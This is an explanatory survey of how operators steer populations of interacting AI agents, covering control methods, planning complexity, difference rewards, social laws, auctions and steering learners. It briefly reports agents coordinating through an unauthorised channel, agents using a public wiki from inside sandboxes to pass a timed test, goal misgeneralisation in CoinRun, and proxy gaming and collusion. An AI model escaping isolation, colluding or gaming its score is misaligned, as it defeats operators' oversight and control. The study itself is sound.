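# Steering populations of interacting AI agents

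## What is being controlled and the two ways to control it

A multi-agent system is a group of computer programs or robots that act in a shared setting and affect one another's results. Examples include robots that share warehouse aisles and programs that trade in the same market. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) described groups of advanced AI agents as rare and often confined to tightly controlled settings. By July 2026, according to *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work in isolation had found an unauthorised channel and begun to coordinate. Whoever sets up such a group has to get good results from it without fully knowing the agents or their surroundings.

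### Agents and populations

An *agent* is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with some independence. Unlike a conveyor belt, a delivery robot that picks its own route is an agent. Some writers use a stricter definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, covers only systems that break high-level objectives into subgoals and change their environment directly through tools. The broader definition suits the study of groups better because much of the evidence comes from simulated learners and small robots that would not meet the stricter one.

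The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up a group of agents and answers for what the group does, such as the company that runs the warehouse. Törnberg argues that accountability has to rest with the operator because anyone can copy, replace or reconfigure an agent, which makes obligations and sanctions hard to enforce on it. A *population* is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, such as two hundred bots bidding for the same concert tickets. Chatbots that each serve a separate customer do not form a population.

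*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in a group that comes from interaction and that nobody could find by examining any one agent alone, like a traffic jam on a road with no obstacle. In June 2026, thousands of AI agents found that a small public wiki accepted edits from inside their sandboxes (the closed environments in which they ran), and they used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards, and nobody had asked them to cooperate. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) reproduced much of the group's structure, including how many agents met on a page and which pieces they built their names from, using simple models in which agents copy whatever they see around them. A good fit does not prove that copying was the cause, though the record is unusually strong because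 it preserves what each agent could see before it wrote.

Interaction between just two agents can change their behavior in ways that testing either one alone would miss. *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (2026) reports 200 rounds of exchange between two copies of GPT-2, a small and early language model, with identical parameters. At the less random of two settings, one class of output stayed rare in both copies when neither read the other's messages. When only one copy read the other's messages, that class became common in the reader alone, and swapping the roles swapped which copy changed.

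*Welfare* measures how well the whole group does by the operator's standard, for instance the average delivery time across a fleet. An *equilibrium* is a state in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. In Feige's lecture notes *Selfish Rounting and Price of Anarchy* (2024), the agents are drivers, and at equilibrium none of them wants to change path. An equilibrium can be stable and still bad for everybody. This happens in a *social dilemma*, where each agent benefits from behaviour that harms the group. For example, if every research agent submits papers to a journal and none reviews them, each saves effort and the journal stops working.

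The agents' goals affect what goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination when agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, and conflict when agents with different goals fail to. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as between sellers who ought to compete. Making each agent faithful to its own user does not prevent conflict, because faithful agents will still clash if their users' interests do.

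### How the agents work

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its surroundings, picks an action according to a rule (its policy) and receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that actions followed by more reward over time become more likely. The operator writes the reward but does not directly write the behaviour, so the agent can learn something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents learned a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the right-hand end, ignoring the coin. A population adds a further difficulty because each learner's surroundings include other learners, so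 a policy that once earned high reward may stop doing so when the others change theirs.

A language-model agent is a model trained to produce text, wrapped in software. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model plans, a "harness" turns its text into actions and feeds back the results, and a "scaffold" supplies tools and memory. The operator can steer such an agent with plain written instructions, without retraining it. But the agent may lose track of a long task or react to a small change of wording, and messages from other agents also arrive as text, alongside the operator's instructions.

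### What the operator may not know

The operator may be wrong about the agents' aims. In CoinRun, even the people who trained the agents were wrong about what the agents were pursuing, and an operator who admits other people's agents to a marketplace knows less than those trainers did.

The operator may also not know how the agents respond to one another. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) studies a system for reading heart ultrasound scans and separates uncertainty that better knowledge can reduce from uncertainty built into the system. It treats uncertainty from interaction as built in, because when a cardiologist and an AI system react to each other, nobody can predict the joint result with certainty from what either does alone. That seems right for any single run, but the operator could still learn what a population usually does,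 provided it tests the agents together.

The state of the environment is a separate gap. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys a new ultrasound device with slightly higher average readings. Every agent still works as designed, but the one that sorts incoming cases keeps applying its old thresholds, so it reports too many abnormal scans and calls in expensive groups of specialist agents for healthy patients.

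Finally, the chosen measure may fail to capture what the operator wants. Törnberg proposes a journal in which operators earn the right to publish by reviewing, and warns that this may lead to superficial reviews if the journal rewards quantity. Better knowledge of the agents would not fix this problem, because agents that pursue the measure perfectly would make the error larger.

### Directive and structural control

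*Directive control* means telling agents what to pursue or do, through objectives, written instructions, training, and plans that assign tasks. An operator may give every agent the group's welfare as its objective, or use difference rewards, which credit each agent with what its presence added to the result.

*Structural control* leaves the agents as they are and changes the conditions under which they interact. The operator can change the rules, the payoffs, the information each agent receives, the connections between agents, or who belongs to the group. Much of the theory comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested choices lead to a wanted outcome. Pierucci and colleagues describe this as a shift from asking which prompts or training produce compliant outputs to asking which environments make compliance an agent's best response.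 Törnberg argues that the same population can produce very different outcomes under different institutions, and proposes testing this on matched populations of agents.

The distinction between the two is not perfectly sharp. *Out of Control* (2025) lists reward functions for individual agents alongside interaction rules, communication protocols and enforced norms, as tools for the same level of a system. A reward that shapes an agent in training is best counted as directive, and a payment the agent receives while working as structural. A preliminary experiment in *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) has features of both. The experimenters never specified what a group of agents should produce on a shared canvas. The agents' work dispersed without constraints and converged when there was a limit on how they described things. In a later phase, the agents had to maximise a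 given quantity, which is an objective even though it didn't specify a result for the group.

Real systems routinely combine both methods. In *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society, users set an agent's long-term objective and send it short commands, while the designers fix the economy in which it produces and trades. The outcome of each command enters the agent's memory and can change its later habits.

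An operator's means of control depend on who else is in the system. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. In a shared marketplace, an operator can instruct only its own agents and needs the other organisations' agreement to change the rules.

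### A hundred agents and two servers

A small example, adapted from a road problem that the economist Arthur Pigou discussed in 1920, makes the comparison exact. Each of a hundred agents has one job to run. It can use a private server, which takes 60 seconds, or a shared one, which takes 0.6 seconds per user, so that with *n* users everyone on it waits 0.6*n* seconds. The operator wants the lowest average wait:

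$$W(n) = \frac{0.6\,n^2 + 60\,(100 - n)}{100}$$

Without intervention, nearly all the agents join the shared server, because it is faster than the private one until almost everyone is using it. They then wait about 60 seconds each. The average wait is lowest at *n* = 50, when half the agents wait 30 seconds and half wait 60, for an average of 45 seconds. A directive operator achieves this by assigning fifty agents to each server. A structural operator adds a charge for using the shared server that agents treat as equal to 30 seconds of waiting. Agents then join until 0.6*n* + 30 = 60, which also gives fifty users.

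The figure of 30 is the total delay in seconds that one more user imposes on the others, at 0.6 seconds for each of fifty people. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) gives the general rule, the Pigouvian toll, as the number of users at the best split multiplied by the extra delay per added user. Without the toll, each agent considers its own wait but not the delay it causes others.

The reduction from 60 to 45 seconds is proportionally the largest possible in problems of this type. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) cites a proof by Roughgarden and Tardos that when delay is a constant plus a fixed amount per user, the total delay under selfish choice is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Perfect steering can therefore remove at most a quarter of the delay.

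These totals treat the charge as a transfer and do not count it as waiting, an assumption that *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) finds in most of the literature. When the charge is included, each agent on the shared server bears 30 seconds of waiting and a payment equivalent to another 30, so no agent is better off than before. If the operator divides the proceeds equally among the hundred agents, each receives the equivalent of 15 seconds, which reduces its total to 45.

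Suppose the operator fixed the split or the charge in advance and got something wrong. The table gives the average wait in seconds, rounded and treating agents as divisible.

| What the operator got wrong | No control | Half-and-half split | Charge of 30 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Shared server takes 1.2 seconds per user | 60 | 60 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| Private server takes 40 seconds | 40 | 35 | 35 | 33.3 |
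| Agents ignore charges | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Agents ignore assignments | 60 | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Agents all react at once to the last queue | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |

With a slower shared server, the fixed split sends fifty agents into a 60-second queue, which is no faster than the private server. The charge of 30 still gives the best possible result, because agents notice the slower server and only 25 of them use it. This is partly luck, because the right charge is half the private server's time, however slow the shared one is, only when delay rises in proportion to the number of users. If delay rose with the square of the number of users, the right charge would be 40, and a charge of 30 would be too low.

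A mistaken assumption about the private server hurts both methods. The best number of users on the shared server falls to about 33. The split still sends 50 there, about 17 too many, while the charge deters all but about 17, which is too few by the same amount.

The remaining rows concern the agents. An agent with no use for money ignores a charge, and an agent that answers to somebody else may ignore an assignment. A charge works only partly if agents respond to only part of it. If they treat it as equal to only 15 seconds, 75 of them use the shared server and the average is 48.75. The last row drops the assumption that agents settle into an equilibrium, which matters for a charge but not for a fixed assignment. If every agent looks at the previous queue and moves at the same moment, they all use the shared server in one round and all leave it in the next, and the average stays at 60 despite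 the charge.

No row covers the case where the operator has chosen the wrong measure. Suppose the operator is responsible for the slowest job. The longest wait is 60 seconds under the assignment, under the charge and with no control, so the improvement to 45 does not help.

Economists know this choice as one between quantities and prices. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), showed that under complete knowledge the two are interchangeable, and that under uncertainty neither turns out to have been optimal afterwards. Which comes closer depends on the case. In his approximation, the advantage of prices is

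$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2\,(B'' + C'')}{2\,C''^2}$$

where σ² measures the planner's uncertainty about the cost of producing one more unit, C″ (positive) is how sharply costs curve and B″ (negative) how sharply benefits do. Orders win when benefits curve more sharply than costs, that is, when a small miss does great harm. Weitzman's example is a rescue that needs a certain number of flights: too few spell disaster, and a price for flights leaves the number uncertain. Prices gain when there are many producers with independent costs, because one price draws more output from whoever happens to be cheap.

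The two-server example is also an easy case for charges. According to *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019), an operator can compute fixed tolls that produce the best traffic flow on any network if it has precise knowledge of the network, the amount of traffic and the users' sensitivity to tolls, but this is a demanding condition. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (2019) shows that with a finite number of agents, tolls equal to the delay each agent causes can have a worse worst-case guarantee than no tolls.

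The same questions therefore apply to any attempt to steer a population, whether in a proof, a laboratory run or a live deployment. What did the operator steer, and what did it have to know to do so? How did the attempt fail, and how far does the result generalize beyond the original agents and setting?

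## Theory of giving a population a goal and a plan

In the two-server example, directive control only required finding the best split, which took one line of arithmetic, and assigning fifty agents to each server. Most tasks, however, run over many steps, and each agent sees only part of the situation. The theory of planning for such groups has exact results on how hard it is to find the best plan, and fairly clear results on how much an operator loses by using a plan that takes less computation to find.

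### The planning problem

The standard model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. Amato's *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it by the parts below. The examples come from a task in which two robots have to move a heavy box.

- a finite set of agents (the two robots)
- a set of states, one for each arrangement of the robots and the box, with probabilities for the starting state
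- a set of actions for each agent, such as lifting or waiting
- a transition function *T*(*s*′ | *s*, **a**), the probability of each next state *s*′ when the state is *s* and the agents take the combination of actions **a**
- a reward function *R*(*s*, **a**), which gives the whole group a single number at each step
- a set of observations for each agent, such as what its own camera shows
- an observation function, the probability of each combination of observations after the agents have acted
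- a horizon, which is the number of steps before the task ends, or a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less

An agent's policy maps its observation history to its next action. A joint policy contains one policy for each agent, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward. The robots act at the same time, and neither sees the other's camera feed.

All the agents in a Dec-POMDP receive the same reward, so none has a reason to work against the others. Karabulut and Braun (2026) point out in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* that self-interested agents need a different model, the partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward. The planner who solves a Dec-POMDP also knows all the probabilities in the list, and these stay fixed. Few operators know that much, so the results below describe directive control under favourable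 conditions.

### Why the best plan is hard to find

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first published in 2000), Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that planning over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. No algorithm can therefore solve every problem of this kind in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Unlike many claims about hard problems, this one doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues think the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

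Planning is easier for a single controller. If it sees the full state, it can find the best plan in polynomial time. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and the known exact methods take exponential time. With no limit on the number of steps, the Dec-POMDP becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer every case. Decentralisation is not the cause, because the problem is already undecidable for one agent with partial information.

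In the proof, planning for two agents is harder than planning for one because neither agent knows what the other has seen. The proof starts from a puzzle known to be NEXP-complete, in which an enormous square grid must be covered with patterned tiles so that all neighbours match. The environment picks two positions on the grid at random and shows one to each agent, and each agent names a tile without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if they are adjacent, the tiles must fit together. The pair is sure to avoid a penalty only if both agents follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid, so planning for them is as hard as solving the puzzle. If they could compare positions first, they would need only two tiles that fit.

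Even small problems have a huge number of plans. Take an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations, and a task of five steps. The agent acts once before it has seen anything, and by its later actions it may have seen any of 2, 4, 8 or 16 sequences of observations. That makes 31 situations with two choices in each, or 2^31 deterministic policies, about two billion. A pair of agents has 2^62 joint policies. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would need about 146 years, and a sixth step would raise the number to 2^126. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) gives the general formula for one agent with |*A*| actions, |*O*| observations and *h* steps:

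$$|A|^{\,(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)}$$

Policies that choose at random can be left out of the search, because some deterministic joint policy is always among the best.

The number of possible policies grows further if policies depend on more than observations. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (2025) counts policies that respond to past states and to the agent's own past actions. In one patrolling problem, each agent has 5^27931 such policies over four steps.

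The number of plans only partly explains why the problem is hard. A central controller that saw both agents' observations and chose both their actions would have 2^682 possible plans for the same five steps, far more than 2^62, but its problem belongs to an easier class. The controller can summarize everything it has seen as a set of probabilities over states and plan from those. An agent in a pair can't do this, because its best action depends on what its partner is about to do, which depends on observations the agent never saw.

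### What cheaper plans give up

Amato points out that NEXP-completeness describes the worst case, and that most real-world problems are too hard to solve optimally anyway. An operator has several options if the problem has helpful structure or if a good but not necessarily optimal plan is acceptable.

One kind of structure is interchangeability, which Karabulut and Braun study in groups where the result depends only on how many agents take each action, not on which ones do. If 8 of 12 such agents take one action and 4 take another, there are 495 ways to arrange this, all with the same result, so the planner needs to store only the two counts. An earlier method counted actions and observations this way, which shrank the description of the problem but greatly increased the number of policies. Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each policy. With two actions, two observations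 and two steps, an agent has 8 policies. Twelve distinguishable agents could combine these policies in about 69 billion ways, but there are only 50,388 different sets of counts.

This makes planning manageable as the number of agents grows, if they fall into a few groups of interchangeable members. It helps much less as the task gets longer. In a five-step task, twelve agents have 2^372 joint policies, and counting can divide that by at most 12 factorial, which leaves about 2^343. The planner then has to prune, building policies step by step and discarding any that another policy always matches or beats.

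Another shortcut is to let each agent respond only to its latest observation. With two observations and two actions, each agent then has only four possible policies, however long the task lasts. Amato warns that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, and recommends them only when the history adds little useful information.

The most common approach in multi-agent reinforcement learning is central training with local execution. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes a training phase that can use any available information, including the true state and the other agents' policies. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own observations. The agents then don't need to communicate while they work, and they don't need a central controller, whose set of possible actions would grow exponentially with the number of agents.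 But the approach requires a separate training phase, for instance in a simulator, and someone who runs a marketplace of other people's agents usually doesn't have one.

One family of these methods splits the group's expected reward into a score for each agent. The simplest version, value decomposition networks, assumes that the group's value is approximately the sum of the individual scores:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

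Here *h* is an agent's history and *a* is its action, and the bold letters are the histories and actions of the whole group. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest score without considering the rest of the group.

The split can fail when an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. Suppose each of the two robots can lift, wait or recharge. The group earns 8 if both lift, loses 12 if only one does, and gets nothing otherwise. If the training data cover all nine combinations equally, lifting earns −5.3 on average and waiting earns −4. The best-fitting sum of individual scores therefore ranks waiting above lifting, so both robots leave the box alone and earn 0 instead of 8. QMIX, a more flexible method, can combine the scores in other ways as long as a higher individual score never lowers the group's, but Amato expects it to fail on the same kind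 of problem. QPLEX can in principle represent every case in which the agents' separate best choices make up the best joint choice. The usual implementations lose some of that generality because they give part of the network the current state but not the group's history.

A second family of methods trains a "critic" that uses all the agents' histories and actions to estimate how well the group will do. Training adjusts each agent's policy towards actions with high estimates, and the critic is not used after training. Under suitable assumptions, training converges, but only to a local optimum, a joint policy that no small adjustment improves.

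### Giving each agent the right credit

Rewarding every agent with the group's score is safe but uninformative. In a group of a hundred, an agent that did something useful may still see the score fall because of what the other ninety-nine did. This is the problem of credit assignment, and Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, offer a solution that people now call the difference reward:

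$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i})$$

*G* is the group's score, *z* is the record of what all the agents did, and *z*₋ᵢ is the same record with agent *i*'s action blanked out. The second term, *G*(*z*₋ᵢ), does not depend on what agent *i* does, so any change in its behaviour that raises *D*ᵢ raises *G* by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from the other agents' actions. To calculate *D*ᵢ, the operator needs to know how the score is calculated, what happened, and which parts of the record the agent affected. It doesn't have to predict how events would have unfolded without the agent.

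Wolpert and colleagues tested this on a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar but not when it is crowded. In their simulation, 168 agents each pick one of seven nights a week. A night is worth most to the group when six agents come, and its value falls towards zero as more arrive. After 2,000 weeks, a typical group with difference rewards scored 13.05, close to the maximum of about 13.2. The score was 6.01 when every agent received the whole group's score as its reward, and 3.25 when the agents present on a night divided its value equally.

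The equal split fails, even though the agents' rewards add up exactly to the group's score, because an agent's share is always larger on a quieter night. The agents therefore spread out until every night has about 24 agents. With the difference reward, a seventh agent on a good night would see that it lowers the total and would stay away. The shared score eventually led to the best result, but it took about 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as the difference reward. It also required information about all seven nights, whereas an agent could calculate its difference reward from the attendance on its own night. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* argues that a shared score is often a poor choice of personal reward for the same two reasons, slow learning and the need for central communication.

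Later methods estimate the comparison when the operator cannot calculate it. COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and compares the critic's estimate for an agent's action with the average estimate for the actions the agent might have taken instead. Amato describes COMA as influential but no longer widely used.

In the two-server example, the difference reward is simple to work out. With *n* users, the shared server produces 0.6*n*² seconds of waiting in total, so the *n*th user adds

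$$0.6n^2 - 0.6(n-1)^2 = 1.2n - 0.6$$

seconds. An agent on the private server adds 60. The 50th user of the shared server adds 59.4 seconds, so it joins. The 51st would add 60.6, so it doesn't. At 50 users, the agent's own wait makes up 30 of the 59.4 seconds, and the other 29.4 are delay to other people, which is almost exactly the charge of 30. The difference reward has the same effect as the charge, but it changes what the agents want instead of what they pay.

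The difference reward also handles one mistake that made the fixed charge fail. If the private server takes 40 seconds, agents with difference rewards stop joining at 33, the best number, because the reward uses the delays that actually occur. A charge that the operator kept recalculating would do equally well. Like the charge, though, the difference reward does not stop the swings when all the agents react at once, because its guarantee covers only one agent changing its behaviour at a time.

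### Wrong goals and poor equilibria

None of these methods checks whether the group's score measures the right thing. Suppose the operator of the two servers scores the average wait over completed jobs. If the agents can only choose a server, this equals the average over all jobs, and lowering it to 45 seconds is what the operator wants. If the agents can also cancel jobs, cancelling one of the 60-second jobs improves the score to about 44.8 seconds. They get the best possible score, 0.6 seconds, by cancelling ninety-nine jobs and running one.

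More powerful search makes this kind of failure more likely. Each plan's score is its real value plus some error, so a search for the highest score tends to pick plans whose errors raise their scores. If value and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, on average half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is error. If errors are occasionally enormous, error can account for nearly all of it. A population has a vast number of joint plans to search, and better credit assignment helps it reach the highest-scoring ones sooner, whether or not the scores are accurate.

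In the bar experiment's near-perfect result, six nights had six agents each, and the remaining 132 agents all went on the same night. Those 132 agents barely affect the score, because a severely overcrowded night adds almost nothing to it and does no harm to the other six nights. An operator who cared about how many agents had a good evening would consider this result a failure.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) lists misaligned proxies as one way control fails, and sub-units working against each other under the same higher goal as another. *Out of Control* proposes using formal control theory to reduce the exploitation of loopholes, because it requires designers to state objectives, constraints and uncertainties precisely. This would help in the server example, where a rule that every job must finish removes the problem. But someone has to think of that rule first, and a system designed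 with precise mathematics will still optimise the wrong objective if it is given one.

Even a correct goal is not always enough. The two robots can both want exactly what the operator wants and still fail to lift the box. If each expects the other to leave it alone, neither gains by lifting, because lifting alone costs the group 12. Both waiting is therefore an equilibrium, although both lifting would be better for everyone. A robot should lift only if it thinks its partner is more than 37.5 percent likely to lift, taking into account that the group also loses 12 if the partner lifts alone. Difference rewards don't change the threshold or the equilibrium, because each robot's reward differs from the group's score only by an amount that robot can't affect. Wolpert and colleagues say that when each agent does the best it can given what the others do, the group is at a "critical point" of its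 score, which need not be the maximum.

A plan helps here in a way that a goal does not. If the operator tells both robots to lift, and each knows that the other has received the instruction, neither has a reason to deviate. The two servers didn't need a plan because, with difference rewards, the only stable split is the best one.

### How much variety a controller needs

Cybernetics, the study of feedback and regulation, offers a more general argument about the limits of central control. W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, from 1956, holds that a controller needs a different response for each situation that calls for one. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014) gives the example of a system with ten states, whose controller must be able to respond appropriately to each.

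Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, put this in terms of information. Let *Y* be the situation and *X* the system's response. If no response serves for two different situations, then knowing the response is enough to identify the situation, and it follows that

$$H(X) \ge H(Y)$$

where *H* is the amount of information, measured in bits.

This can be used to argue against central control. If each of a hundred agents faces its own independent yes-or-no condition, the group faces 2^100 possible situations, or 100 bits if each condition is equally likely either way. An operator who chooses among about a thousand group-wide instructions has only about 10 bits. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) applies the argument to human hierarchies, arguing that their largest-scale decisions can be no more complex than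 the people at the top can manage. *The Inherent Instability of Disordered Systems* (2018) adds that central control produces large-scale coordination but reduces small-scale variety.

This argument is weakened by the fact that, under the law, only situations that need different responses count. The operator of the two servers can ignore which agents are on the shared server and track only how many there are, and a single charge then gives the best result. The law's condition is also necessary but not sufficient, so a controller with plenty of responses may still choose the wrong ones.

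The same argument also counts against purely local control. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that a national government will handle education policy badly if every town has different needs, while separate cities would handle international trade policy badly on their own. Local control also has practical problems. *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, an Interconnects blog post about groups of drones, reports that even basic tasks such as flocking broke down in the author's simulator when messages between agents sometimes failed to arrive.

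Most importantly, agents can supply responses themselves instead of relying on the centre for all of them. If a hundred agents each check their own condition and respond to it, they supply the 100 bits, even if one planner wrote all their policies in advance. Ashby's law is therefore a good argument against deciding everything centrally while the agents are at work, but a much weaker one against central planning or training beforehand, as long as the planner prepared the agents for the conditions they meet.

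*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) presents the law as a theorem for designing AI agents and concludes that an agent's capability depends on the range of situations it can cover as well as on computing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* applies the law to the people in charge. It argues that they can lose control without any AI system gaining it, either because their skills decline or because AI produces more than they can deal with, as when fake submissions swamp research journals.

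*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses the law to argue that a one-off audit can't be the only oversight of a fleet of agents, because the fleet keeps producing new behaviour after the audit. It describes this as an application of the law, not a proof. A proof would require counting the behaviours that need different responses, and there is no obvious way to list these when agents communicate in free text.

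## Theory of shaping rules, payoffs and networks

The simplest form of structural control is to forbid some actions and let the agents make their own plans with the rest.

### Social laws

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) discusses a plan to fill a university building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could write the code for all of them, but would have to revise it whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could negotiate whenever their paths crossed, but they might then spend most of their time negotiating. A *social law* is a restriction that all the programmers accept in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, they avoid head-on collisions without a controller or any messages.

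A law can also restrict too much. Banning all movement would prevent collisions, but it would also stop robots from reaching their destinations. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore have the designer list the states that an agent may need to start from or reach. They call a law *useful* if, for any two of these states, the agent has a legal plan that is certain to take it from one to the other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

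They show how much this slows robots on a square grid with *n* rows and *n* columns. If the robots can't sense one another, one safe law makes them all follow the same winding loop through every square. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot that needs the square just behind it then has to travel 9,999 steps. If each robot can detect others one square away, a looser law works. It sets up one-way lanes, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes how robots move inside the blocks between lanes. A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid then takes about *t* + 2*n*, so a trip of *n* steps takes about three times as long. The proof assumes that the grid is large and that the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of *n*.

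Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. The problem is hard because prohibitions interact. In the proof, an agent has to pass through a chain of states, and each step offers a few actions. Each action works only if the law forbids some other action, which a later step may need.

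This is still an easier class of problem than finding the best joint plan, and the operator has to solve it only once, before the agents start work. It also becomes manageable in some realistic cases, such as when an agent's state splits into a few parts (location and arm position, for example) and only a few laws affect each part.

When a problem has several useful laws, *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) recommends the one with the fewest constraints, because it leaves an agent the most room to adapt when its abilities or goals change.

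All of this assumes that the agents obey the laws. Shoham and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if some don't, and Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational. The operator then has to make obedience rational, for instance with an expected penalty that exceeds the gain from breaking the law.

### Auctions and private information

Mechanism design assumes that agents obey only when it suits them. Suppose an operator wants to give a server to whichever of two agents values it more. One values it at 10 and the other at 7, but only the agents know this. If the operator asks them, both will exaggerate. In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, each agent submits a sealed bid, and the higher bidder wins but pays the other's bid.

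Bidding its true value is then an agent's best choice, whatever the other agent does, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If the agent with value 7 bids 11 to beat a bid of 10, it wins but pays 10, a loss of 3. If the agent with value 10 bids less than 10, it pays no less when it wins, and it risks losing a server it could have won at a profit. Both therefore bid truthfully, and the operator can give the server to the agent that values it more without knowing either value beforehand. That agent pays 7 and gains 3.

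The guarantee covers only agents that act separately. If the two collude, the weaker bidder can bid zero, so the winner gets the server for nothing and gains 10 instead of 3. It can then give its partner half of the extra 7. The partner can't profit by breaking the deal as long as the winner still bids 10, because it would have to pay 10 for something worth 7 to it. The server still goes to the agent that values it most, so the only harm is to the operator's revenue. A minimum price of 5 would limit the loss, but an operator who knows little about the values may set the minimum too high and sell nothing.

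Other goals are out of reach even without collusion. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can guarantee all the trades worth making between one buyer and one seller under the following conditions:

- Each side privately knows its own value, and the two values are independent.
- The ranges of possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a trade is worthwhile.
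- Both sides take part voluntarily.
- Nobody outside the trade subsidises it.

The obvious extension of the second-price auction shows why. Suppose the buyer values an item at 10 and the seller at 7. To make truth-telling best for both, the buyer should pay the seller's value, 7, and the seller should receive the buyer's value, 10. Each side then gains 3, but the trade creates only 3 in total, so the operator has to add the other 3. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no cleverer payment scheme avoids a deficit on average.

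The loss can be moderate. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best unsubsidised mechanism lets the two trade only when the buyer's value is at least 0.25 above the seller's, and it achieves about 84 percent of the possible gains from trade. An operator can recover the rest by paying a subsidy or making participation compulsory. The loss also shrinks quickly in markets with many buyers and sellers.

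### Paying learners to change equilibrium

Agents have little to learn in an auction where telling the truth is their best strategy. In many other settings, they learn through repeated play and may settle in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) ask whether an operator can move agents to a better equilibrium without paying them forever.

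The result assumes very little about how the agents learn. An agent's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy in every round so far. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero, and many standard learning algorithms have this property. The operator knows the game and a limit on the agents' regret, watches what they do, and can pay them but not fine them.

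Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Each earns 0.5 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Two agents that have learned to choose A will stay there, because an agent that switches alone earns nothing. The operator now offers each agent a bonus of 0.1 for choosing B, plus 1 if its partner chooses A. Choosing B then earns 1.1 whatever the partner does, while choosing A earns at most 0.5. Once both have switched, the operator pays each agent only the 0.1 bonus.

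A smaller bonus costs less but gives the agents a weaker reason to switch, so they may take longer. Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance payment against delay by setting a smaller bonus for longer runs. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds *T*, the average payment and the share of rounds off target both shrink at least as fast as *T*^(−1/4), so the guaranteed limit on the total payment grows as *T*^(3/4). With ten thousand times as many rounds, the limit on the total payment is a thousand times higher, and the limit on the average payment is a tenth as high.

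These limits shrink slowly. For two agents whose regret is at most √*T*, a million rounds guarantee only that the average payment is below about 0.18 per agent, where a round of the game pays at most 1. The agents may be off target in up to 9 percent of rounds. The paper does not try to find the tightest constants, so real learners may do better.

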